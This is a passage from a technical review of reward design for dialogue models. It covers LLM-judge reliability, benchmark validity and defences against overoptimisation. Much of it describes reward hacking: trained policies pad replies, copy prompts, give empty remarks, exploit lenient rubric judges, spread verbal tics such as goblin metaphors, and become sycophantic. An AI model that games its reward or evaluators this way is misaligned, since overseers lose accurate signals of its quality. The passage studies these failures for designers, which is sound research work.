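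Word overlap fails the third test, as the paraphrase about hounds showed, and a judge that penalizes every change of circumstance fails the fifth. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) automates tests of both kinds. It inverts a reply's meaning to check that the verdict changes, and paraphrases the reply or alters its layout to check that the verdict stays the same.

Small judges do badly on such tests. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had a Mistral model write two replies to each conversation, one designed to satisfy a criterion and one to violate it. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model then judged each reply separately. Over 493 pairs, its verdict changed in the right direction 37.7% of the time, stayed the same 39.6% of the time and changed in the wrong direction 17.8% of the time. Random yes-or-no answers would give 25%, 50% and 25%. The researchers inspected the pairs to confirm the intended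 contrast, so flawed pairs probably don't explain the result.

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tested padding by adding repeated sentences to good replies and asking a compressed 7-billion-parameter Qwen model which version was better. The model chose the padded version in 3 of 40 English comparisons (7.5%) and 10 of 40 Hindi ones (25%). With so few comparisons, the difference between the languages may be chance. The model was also unreliable across all of KC's edits in English, where swapping the order of the two replies changed its verdict for 37% of pairs.

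Preference models can become less accurate after edits that should make no difference. *reWordBench* (2025) reworded their inputs while preserving either the meaning or the correct ranking, and the accuracy of leading models dropped substantially, sometimes to well below chance. Training a model to give paraphrases similar scores reduced the drop in accuracy by about half on one set of difficult chats.

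Labeling a text as contradictory because it was edited to contain a contradiction is reliable only if the edit succeeded. In *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, people saw a contradiction in 84 of 100 examples with a simple inserted contradiction, but in only 17 of 40 examples of a subtler kind. A detector that finds no contradiction in the other examples may be right. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) discards edits that changed nothing important, cut the text short or could not apply, such as a reversal of cause and effect in a text that contains neither. It also varies the number of damaged sentences from one to three and uses heavy but harmless paraphrasing as a control. A designer can then require that a contradiction change the score more than harmless paraphrasing does.

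Testing a detector of contradictions across turns requires longer text. Shil and Samui wrote six conversations to test separate parts of their detector, including one where the user legitimately revises an earlier statement. Six conversations are enough to find a broken rule, but too few to estimate an error rate.

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generates test conversations automatically. Each item is a pair of conversations about the same documents, one of which has a flaw in a single turn, such as a contradiction of an earlier turn. The judge must identify the worse conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. It gets credit only if all three are right, so a lucky guess about which conversation is worse doesn't count. The test also showed that weaker judges tend to name the same type of flaw whatever the actual problem, which a test of the overall verdict alone would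 miss.

The two conversations in a pair differ throughout, because a judge comparing two otherwise identical texts could look for the difference. This matters less for a reward that scores one reply at a time, where a one-line edit is a fair test because the judge never sees the unedited version.

### Whether benchmark scores predict training results

All these checks use fixed text. Whether they also predict the outcome of training depends partly on how the designer uses the score.

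Benchmark scores predict a preference model's performance well when it only chooses among replies that have already been written. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested 113 preference models on *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of good and bad replies. They also used each model to choose the best of 16 candidates on a range of other tasks. Benchmark scores and task results correlated at 0.87.

When Malik and colleagues used 17 of the preference models as rewards for PPO training, however, benchmark scores only roughly identified the weakest. Those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Results dropped sharply when a preference model had a different starting model from the policy, or had been trained on different prompts, even if its benchmark score was high.

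In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two language-model judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with rewards from each judge, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, but the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

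Lai and colleagues suggest that RRM-32B often reached the right verdict for a bad reason. In their example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and a judge correctly picks the kinder of two replies but bases its choice on the reply's bullet points. A policy trained on such verdicts could learn to write bullet points instead of being kind. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

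Across the seven judges, accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the trained policy, compared with 0.92 to 0.96 for the share of cases with both the right verdict and a sound reason. With so few judges, the one collapse, with RRM-32B, has a large effect on these figures. Without that judge, the published scores give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure. Accuracy therefore tracked policy quality fairly well among the other six judges but did not predict the collapse. Checking reasons looks promising, but Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and graded the judges against them, so the stricter measure may partly reflect how closely a judge resembles Gemini.

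The largest recent test reaches a similar conclusion about accuracy. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models to answer medical, legal and financial questions, using various judges to grade the answers against checklists. They measured each judge's agreement with three stronger reference models as an F1 score. On hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both scored about 0.76. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained with the Gemma judge was among the best, while one trained with the Qwen judge ended up worse than before training. A judge that scored only 0.54 gave poor results and left the smallest policy much worse than before training.

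The Qwen failure is hard to reconcile with Malik and colleagues' advice to match the preference model to the policy, because the judge and the policy were copies of the same model. Self-judging does not always fail, however. In Lai and colleagues' experiments, the same Qwen model raised its average score from 53.9 to 58.1 with itself as the judge. None of these studies isolates the cause.

There are good theoretical reasons for accuracy to be a loose guide. GRPO training depends on how the rewards rank several replies to the same prompt, so a judge that scores them all too low by the same amount does no harm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) also points out that accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, though some are harmless to training or even help it. Weighting errors by their likely harm usually improved the prediction of training results, but the correlation could still be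 weak.

The replies used to test a reward also matter. According to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), accuracy on a benchmark can mislead because training applies the reward only to the policy's own outputs. Testing on replies that better match those outputs may therefore help. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for preferences that differ between users, reports that its scores correlate much more strongly with the performance of trained policies than other benchmarks' scores do.

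For now, a designer can use a benchmark to reject weak detectors but not to choose between good ones. A short trial run, such as training on each score separately as Mesgar and colleagues did, gives more direct evidence of how a reward will change the policy.

### An evaluator that the policy was not trained against

Song and colleagues graded their finished models with a second NLI model, DIIN. In training, they combined the consistency reward with a naturalness reward from a network that learned to tell human replies from generated ones. The table shows DIIN's labels and two measures of quality, perplexity (lower is better) and Distinct-2 (higher is better).

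| Rewards used | Entails the persona | Contradicts the persona | Perplexity | Distinct-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13.23% | 12.08% | 34.5 | 0.082 |
| Consistency (BERT) | 17.13% | 7.19% | 41.3 | 0.052 |
| Consistency (weaker classifier) and naturalness | 18.71% | 5.93% | 30.2 | 0.129 |
| Consistency (BERT) and naturalness | 19.07% | 5.56% | 29.9 | 0.128 |
| Human replies | 48.00% | 1.16% | – | – |

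The best results from competing models were 14.62% for entailment and 9.00% for contradiction, so the gain was not limited to scores from the classifier that supplied the reward. The comparison between classifiers also fits the newer evidence on accuracy. The weaker classifier labeled 81.3% of the Dialogue NLI test pairs correctly and BERT labeled 89.1% correctly, but the policies trained with them were almost equally consistent.

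An outside evaluator should measure more than the property the reward targets. DIIN detected far fewer contradictions after training with the consistency reward alone. But perplexity rose and the share of distinct word pairs fell by more than a third, so the replies had become less fluent and more alike.

DIIN is not fully independent of the reward classifiers, however. It learned from the same Dialogue NLI labels, so it may share their errors. Song and colleagues first asked people to rate the models' consistency directly, but the judges called most of the sampled replies neutral and the results were not statistically significant. They then had five people rate 150 pairs of a reply and a persona fact for each of DIIN's labels. Of the pairs DIIN labeled as entailment, just over half received an average rating on the entailment side of the scale. This supports DIIN as a rough measure, but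 many of its labels may be wrong.

Using evaluators from several developers reduces the risk of shared errors but does not remove it. Plesner and colleagues averaged the scores of Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Two experts reviewed 50 of the Claude model's verdicts and found no mistakes, but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. If a fault occurs in only 2% of replies, a false-alarm rate of a few percent would produce more false alarms than real cases.

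Strong evaluators cost more. In Plesner and colleagues' tests, grading 1,000 answers cost $133.20 with the Claude model and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B. A designer can use the cheaper judge to score every rollout and the expensive one to check a sample.

### Plotting the run and reading samples

An outside score is most useful when a designer measures it throughout training and plots it against the reward. If both rise, the reward is still tracking the intended property. If the reward keeps rising while the outside score levels off or falls, further training is probably teaching the policy to exploit the reward. In Lai and colleagues' two runs, the collapse was visible only in the periodic outside tests, not in the reward curves. A designer who tested only at the end would have found the collapse but couldn't have identified the last good version of the policy.

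Samples have to be large enough to show a change in the fault being measured. Even an evaluator that made no mistakes would have to grade roughly 2,300 replies from each version of the policy to detect reliably that contradictions had fallen from 2% to 1% of replies. Smaller samples can still reveal a large drop in quality.

Designers also need to read conversations, because metrics cover only what someone has decided to measure. If a new habit appears in one conversation in 20, someone who reads ten has only a 40% chance of seeing it, and would need to read about 59 for a 95% chance. A random sample shows how common a habit is, while the highest-scoring conversations are the best place to look for one that the reward favours. Comparing replies to the same prompts from before and after training makes a change in style easier to spot.

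Reading the judge's explanations also helps, because the score alone doesn't show errors like the self-contradictory verdicts in Abdulhai and colleagues' student task.

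## How a policy games these rewards

A policy picks its words partly at random, so some of its replies happen to exploit a gap in the scoring, and training reinforces those replies.

Suppose 1% of a policy's replies contain a trick that earns full reward, while its other replies earn nothing. If GRPO samples 16 replies to each prompt, the trick will appear at least once for about 15% of prompts. When it appears exactly once, normalising the rewards gives that reply a signal of 3.9 and each of the others −0.26. The signals would be the same if that reply earned only slightly more than the others.

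An exploit therefore spreads only if it appears in the rollouts and earns more reward than the alternatives. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call these two properties discoverability and exploitability. To study them, they plant known biases in a judge, which lets them identify when the policy begins to exploit each one.

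### Five gaps in the scoring

The simplest exploit is to copy the text that the reply is checked against. The policy's prompt contains the persona and the recent turns, and language models readily copy from their prompts, so copies appear in the rollouts early in training. A copied persona fact entails itself, which is why Mesgar and colleagues' policy ended up repeating its persona.

A policy can also avoid penalties by saying nothing that a judge can check. Suppose a yes-or-no judge flags 10% of replies with real content, and the policy can't predict which ones. Suppose also that, before training, 10% of the policy's replies are empty remarks such as "That's interesting", which the judge never flags. Under the KL-penalised objective, the share of empty remarks settles at 45% if $\beta = 0.05$ and at more than 99.9% if $\beta = 0.01$. Nobody seems to have documented a clear case of this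 in a policy trained for consistency. Mesgar and colleagues' non-repetition run came close because nearly all its labels were neutral, but its reward did not check consistency.

A policy can also repeat a point in new words. If an exact repeat and a paraphrase both appear in the rollouts, an overlap score penalises only the repeat, so training shifts probability to the paraphrase. There seems to be no documented case of a reward causing this either. The closest example is a GPT-2 model that Arora and colleagues blocked from repeating any 3-gram. It still repeated itself in slightly different words, but the block was an output filter, so the model had not learned to evade it.

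Detectors also have a limited range, and repetition outside it is not penalized. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a measure that Xiaomi uses for its MiMo model, which counts a repeated call to an outside tool only if both calls are in the same response and have identical arguments. Xiaomi published it as a measurement, not as a reward, but a policy trained on it could avoid the penalty by repeating the call one turn later or changing an argument slightly. The clearest observed case of repetition outside a detector's range is a habit that spread across ChatGPT's conversations, described below.

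The remaining exploits use features that raise an evaluator's score but have nothing to do with the intended property. Any such feature can spread through a policy's replies. These are the best-documented exploits, and they include the common sentences that Shi and colleagues' classifier scored higher and the policy that opened many replies with "Okay".

### Exploits against a small judge

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) observed several of these exploits in one experiment. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to predict what a person would say next in DailyDialog, a collection of about 13,000 short everyday dialogues. The policy wrote 16 replies to each prompt, and another copy of the same Qwen model judged them against the person's actual reply, which the policy could not see. This judge gave up to 1 point for similar meaning and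 up to 1 for including all the relevant information. One version of the policy replied directly, while another wrote out its reasoning first.

Before training, the researchers tested possible criteria and dropped intention and style because even the scores from Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest judge they tried, correlated with human ratings at only about 0.35. On the two criteria they kept, Claude's scores correlated with human ratings at above 0.5 on 50 samples, and Qwen's scores correlated with Claude's at above 0.5 on 100 samples. This is weak support for using Qwen, because if both correlations were exactly 0.5, Qwen's correlation with human ratings could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.

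The judge's scores rose throughout training. To check the result, two people compared 100 replies from each model with real replies, without knowing which were which. A model whose replies were as good as the real ones would win about half the time.

| Training | Judge's reward (maximum 2) | Mean log-probability of the real reply | Win rate against the real reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | −3.56 | 36.5% |
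| Judge's reward, direct reply | 1.4 | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's reward, reasoning first | 1.8 | −10.2 | 0% |
| Imitating real replies | – | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Reasoning rewarded for making the real reply more probable | – | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The human comparison is much stronger evidence than the log-probabilities that the policies were gaming the reward. The untrained model won more than a third of its comparisons, while neither policy trained on the judge's reward won any. The log-probabilities alone would not prove gaming, because reinforcement learning concentrates probability on high-scoring replies, which can make any particular human reply less likely even if the policy's own replies are good.

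Gandhi and colleagues list five exploits that the policies learned:

- very long replies
- needless restatement of details from the conversation
- superfluous clarifying questions
- several alternative replies in parentheses
- word-for-word repetition of recent turns

In one published example, the direct policy wrote an implausibly long monologue full of tangential worries. The reasoning policy was excessively polite and kept repeating its affirmations.

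Several of these habits are sensible ways to match a hidden answer. If one guess has a 20% chance of matching it, five independent guesses in parentheses have a 67% chance of including a match. Repeating a recent turn probably helps because the real reply is usually on the same topic. Length helps because the information criterion checks only whether the real reply's content is present. A judge could apply that criterion perfectly and still reward padding, so the criterion's wording was partly to blame.

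Reasoning made the problem worse when the reward came from the judge, but it helped when the reward was the probability of the real reply. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies whatever the training objective rewards. The KL penalty didn't prevent the gaming, perhaps because its weight was small (0.001 in the paper's text, but 0.01 in its table of settings).

The researchers filtered out some of the simpler exploits and added a reward based on length, but this led to other exploits. All the exploits worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers hadn't used in training because of its cost and rate limits. Exploits learned against one judge therefore carry over only partly to a stronger one. But a policy trained against Claude might have learned different exploits that did work on it.

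### Gaming written criteria

Many newer rewards use a rubric, a list of written criteria that a judge marks as met or not met. The reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that this reward, like other weighted sums, lets a response make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones. Suppose a rubric for chat gives 4 points for not contradicting the persona and 2 each for acknowledging the partner's message, asking a question and staying under 50 words. A reply that contradicts the persona but meets the three easy criteria earns 6 out of 10, while a consistent reply that misses all three earns 4.

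Rubrics can fail because the judge misapplies the criteria or because the criteria leave something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured the two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three other models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same answers against the same criteria but was not used in training.

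To track the judge's errors, the researchers compared versions of the policy 25 training steps apart and looked at the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these that all three panel members rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_c w_c N_c J_c}{\sum_c w_c N_c}.$$

Here $w_c$ is the weight of criterion $c$, $N_c$ is 1 if the judge newly credited it, and $J_c$ is 1 if the whole panel rejected it.

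| Judge used in training | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini, the reward kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off. The exploitation rate rose similarly for medical policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem was not limited to a small policy.

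Part of that rise could happen without any new exploits, because the judge's random errors make up a larger share of the newly credited criteria once a policy stops improving. But a separate test suggests that the later training did harm. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept nearly all of its gain.

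Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the type of mistake the judge made. In 36% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it credited something the answer did not state, and in 29% it accepted a loose match, such as an answer on the right topic that did not make the required claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same for both.

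The study did not cover persona chat, but the same mistakes could reward familiar exploits there. If a criterion says "recalls the partner's job and adds something new", a judge that accepts replies meeting only half of it would reward one that just copies the earlier line. A judge that credits unstated content could rate an empty reply as "in character as a nurse".

The criteria themselves caused the other problem. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and omission criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Rules against repetition and contradiction belong to the second group, so a rubric for chat could also give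 them too little weight.

The effect on quality was large even with the stronger judge. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained medical policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but without it, the same three models preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The conciseness scale explicitly penalised repetition and padding, and the policy's answers had become 2.8 times as long.

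However, the judgements without the rubric were not entirely neutral. Their instructions were to score an answer listing many items with several errors below a shorter, accurate one, which may have favoured the original model. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained each combination of judge and subject only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs.

### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

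OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the most detailed account by a developer of how a reward spread a verbal habit. After GPT-5.1 launched, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not seem alarming at first, but staff and users noticed a much bigger one with GPT-5.4.

The words were concentrated in conversations where users had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. Those conversations accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so goblin mentions were about 78 times as frequent per response there as elsewhere. The personality's prompt called for playful language, which explained part of the pattern.

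OpenAI then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with these creatures higher, doing so in 76.2% of the datasets examined. The developers had unintentionally rewarded creature metaphors along with playfulness.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. OpenAI suggests that reusing the model's outputs could reinforce the habit. Rewarded replies contain more goblins, some of those replies become examples for a later round of imitation, and the model then produces goblins more readily. A search of the imitation data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing the two words. It also turned up other overused creatures, including raccoons, trolls,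 ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the developers found the cause. Goblin mentions increased again in that model, which never had the Nerdy setting. The account does not describe a matching training run without the faulty reward, so the evidence for the cause is indirect. Still, the comparison of outputs for the same task and the parallel rise in goblin mentions with and without the prompt both suggest that the reward was the cause.

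A single goblin metaphor can be the playful touch the developers wanted. It becomes a fault when the model repeats it across conversations, which a reward that scores one output at a time can't detect. The policy therefore exploited both the reward's preference for an irrelevant feature and its failure to compare outputs across conversations.

Wu and colleagues give less detail about the cause of an earlier OpenAI case, a 2025 update that made GPT-4o overly validating. OpenAI's standard evaluations and preference signals missed the change, and the company later withdrew the update. The habit was a general manner rather than a fixed phrase, but preference training is a plausible source of such habits. Wu and colleagues cite research on older models, which found that replies matching the user's view often received higher preference ratings.

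Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude had been telling users to go to sleep. Anthropic employee Sam McAllister called this a "character tic" that the company hoped to fix in future models, but did not identify a cause. An outside researcher suggested it came from the training data. It would be premature to call this reward gaming without evidence that a reward favoured the behaviour.

### Faults that predate the reward

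A fault in a trained policy may come from its starting model. Abdulhai and colleagues reminded their untrained models to stay in role at every step and regenerated replies that fell out of role, yet inconsistencies remained. About 34% of the untrained patient's lines conflicted with its persona, compared with 10% after reinforcement learning. Someone who saw only the trained model could blame the reward for contradictions that training had made less common.

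The looping conversation about names and ages in the 2016 film-subtitle study is harder to classify. The reward could not detect the loop or penalize it, but that does not show that training caused it.

To tell the difference, a designer can run the starting model and the trained policy on the same prompts. If the habit is more common after training, the designer can then check whether the reward scores replies with the habit higher than similar replies without it. A habit that was equally common before training may still reveal a gap in the detector, but it isn't evidence that the policy learned to exploit that gap.

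### Improvements that an outside measure misses

A designer can also mistake a real improvement for gaming, because the measure used to detect gaming can be wrong. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures gaming by how much higher a policy scores with the training judge than with a stronger judge from another model family. It also tracks the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the stronger judge rejects. The paper cautions that the stronger judge is not ground truth, so the policy may have met some of those rejected criteria.

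Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with medical experts' verdicts, using an F1 score out of 100 that averaged performance on passes and failures. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2, about the same as the three panel members, which scored between 79.7 and 80.9. Requiring all three to agree that an answer had failed gave 80.5. So when the panel rejects something that GPT-OSS-120B has credited, the panel may be wrong, and some of the 15% to 21% exploitation rate for medicine could be improvement that the panel failed to recognise.

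GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 on the same test, only about four points lower, although training against it went much worse. The test used answers from older GPT-4 models that had not been trained against any of these judges, so it did not measure how well the judges would evaluate a policy that had adapted to them.

Consistency scores have a similar weakness. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may penalise justified changes in tone or perspective. For example, a simulated patient might start out hopeless and, after a long and useful conversation, agree to try one small change. A judge that compares every line with the original persona could mark this as a contradiction, though a therapist might find it realistic. If a new version of the policy produced more conversations like this, its consistency score would fall even as the simulation improved. To find out whether a lower score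 reflected more realistic change or more contradictions, a designer would need people to compare conversations from the two versions without knowing which version produced each one.

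## Defences against gaming, and how well they hold

Designers can try to limit gaming of an imperfect reward by optimising it less, combining several judges, or changing the reward as exploits appear. Researchers have tested most of these defences on preference models, not on detectors of repetition or contradiction.

People read two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, describe language models as a cheaper substitute for these people. The usual training method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that reply $y^+$ beats reply $y^-$ with probability

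$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))}},$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $r$ is the score. Training adjusts $r$ to make the recorded choices probable. A reply that leads by 0.5 should win 62% of comparisons, and one that leads by 2 should win 88%. The comparisons give little guidance on replies unlike any that people have judged, and a policy in training soon starts to write such replies.

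### Stopping early and staying close

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy optimises such a score for too long. Human labels would have cost too much, so they had a preference model with 6 billion parameters label 100,000 pairs of replies. They trained smaller preference models on those labels, then optimised policies against the small models and graded the results with the large one.

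The large model's score, which counts as true quality here, first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Two formulas fitted the true quality well, one for picking the best of $n$ sampled replies and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best of } n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

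The constant $a$ describes the early gain, and $b$ describes how quickly the small model's errors reduce it. Under the first formula, quality peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak.

Picking the best of $n$ candidates moves the output distribution by about $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.4 for ten candidates and only 10 for 60,000. Reinforcement learning can keep moving it with every update. This fits the results of Shi and colleagues, whose classifier worked well for choosing among ten candidates but badly as a reward.

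The KL penalty helped less than its wide use suggests. True quality was the same with or without the penalty at any given distance from the starting model. The penalty only made the policy settle sooner, much as early stopping would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate preference model. Correcting for length did not stop the decline.

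Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, they show that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}.$$

Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, the data cannot support further optimisation. More data helps only slowly. In this simple form, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only 40%. The formula closely fitted experiments over that range, although a plain logarithm did almost as well for the smallest preference models. The experiments selected or reweighted replies from a fixed model and used a 70-billion-parameter preference model in place of people, so nobody has yet confirmed the formula for policy training.

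In theory, weakening the KL penalty greatly amplifies errors in the reward. Under the KL-penalised objective, the ideal policy gives each reply a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If the reward overrates a reply by $\delta$, its odds against an equally good reply grow by a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. For an error of 0.5, that factor is 2.7 when $\beta = 0.5$ and 148 when $\beta = 0.1$. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that the harm from a faulty reward can grow exponentially in this way. This is compatible with the 2022 result that distance determined quality, because a weaker penalty lets the policy move further.

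A penalty on distance, however, discourages good changes as well as bad ones. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage without repairing the reward. According to *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), reasoning models that stayed closer to their starting point during initial training on fixed data gamed the reward more during later reinforcement learning.

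Some developers have dropped the penalty for tasks where a program can check the answer, because it slows learning. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues propose a replacement for tasks that need a judge or a preference model (*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). They subtract a multiple of the squared size of the training gradient, which steers the policy towards regions where small changes to the model barely affect the reward. They argue that exploits, such as a wrong answer in a format that confuses the judge, tend to be narrow peaks in the reward.

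The method beat a KL penalty in the paper's experiments, and it kept a small policy from exploiting a 1.5-billion-parameter judge on school mathematics. But the proof assumes continuous actions, whereas words are discrete, and it does not cover a reward that is wrong over a broad region. Opening with "Okay" could be an exploit of this kind, because the word fits in front of almost any reply.

### Averaging several judges

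If scorers make different mistakes, a policy that exploits one scorer's mistakes may not succeed against the rest. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?* with ensembles of five scorers. They trained five copies of a language model from scratch with different random seeds, then trained each copy five times to score replies. The 25 scorers were almost equally accurate on familiar data. But on new replies, two scorers built on different copies gave their highest scores to different replies out of 16 candidates more than half the time.

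Ensembles did help. When the largest scorers picked summaries, the chosen summary beat one from the starting model 85.3% of the time with a single scorer, 87.3% with five scorers built on the same copy, and 90% with five built on different copies. A larger model trained on the same preference data judged these comparisons, so it may have shared some of the scorers' errors.

The policy still learned to exploit errors shared by all five reward models in the ensemble. In assistant dialogues, about 8% of the replies that people had compared contained lists, and lists were equally common among preferred and rejected replies. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's replies contained lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the source text.

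A third task, closer to consistency, used an ensemble of NLI classifiers to score whether a summary agreed with its source. Policies trained on this reward wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, and every classifier in the ensemble gave them high scores. These summaries left out details that could be checked, and a dialogue model can do the same by replying "That's interesting".

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, set out the arithmetic. Suppose each of $J$ judges makes errors with variance $s^2$, and any two judges' errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The error of their average has variance

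$$s^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

Averaging over more judges does not remove the error they share, so with $\rho = 0.6$, five judges are worth about 1.5 independent ones, and a hundred are worth fewer than 1.7.

Disagreement between judges does not reveal an error they all share. If every judge overrates the same reply by the same amount, the scores look exactly as they would if the reply were that much better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can separate the two cases, so a designer needs an outside measure of quality. That measure needs small random errors, because they look like an error shared by all the judges.

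Designers can also combine the scores more cautiously than by averaging. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several common rules come from one formula,

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-r/\beta}\bigr],$$

where the expectation runs over the judges and $\beta$ is again the weight of the KL penalty. Suppose four judges give a reply 1 and the fifth gives it −1. A very large $\beta$ yields the mean, 0.6, and a very small one yields the minimum, −1, while $\beta = 1$ yields 0.18. When all five agree, the formula returns their common score whatever $\beta$ is, so it offers no protection against a shared mistake.

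Caution also leads to wrongful penalties when the judges look for contradictions. If three judges each wrongly flag 8% of consistent replies, independently of one another, penalising any reply that at least one of them flags would punish 22% of consistent replies. Requiring two of the three to agree cuts that to 2%, but misses contradictions that only one judge detects.

### Narrower penalties and changing criteria

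A narrower penalty does less damage to good replies. *VAGEN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains models to act on what they see, for example by pushing boxes around a puzzle. The model describes the scene and predicts what will happen next, and a judge compares its statements with the true state of the puzzle. The reward reportedly subtracts 0.1 only when an answer is both repetitive and wrong, so a model can repeat a correct description of an unchanged scene without penalty.

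The same rule would suit some of the dialogue cases described earlier. A system could repeat its donation instructions to a user who asked for a reminder, but it would lose reward for thanking a user twice for a donation the user had refused. However, it is hard to decide what counts as wrong in most conversations, because they have no true state to check against, as a puzzle does.

When the reward is based on a list of written criteria, a designer can vary which ones count. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random share of the criteria at each training step, always keeping at least three. It scores all replies to a prompt against the same shortened list, so their rewards remain comparable. This is meant to prevent a stock phrase that satisfies one criterion from raising the reward at every step.

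The researchers trained Qwen models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then graded them on separate benchmarks with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much. The table gives Sonnet's scores for the 8-billion-parameter models.

| Training questions | Criteria removed | Best score in 600 steps | Mean over steps 400–600 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | none | 31.2 | 28.2 |
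| Medicine | about 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 |
| Medicine | about 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | none | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | about 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| Science | about 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

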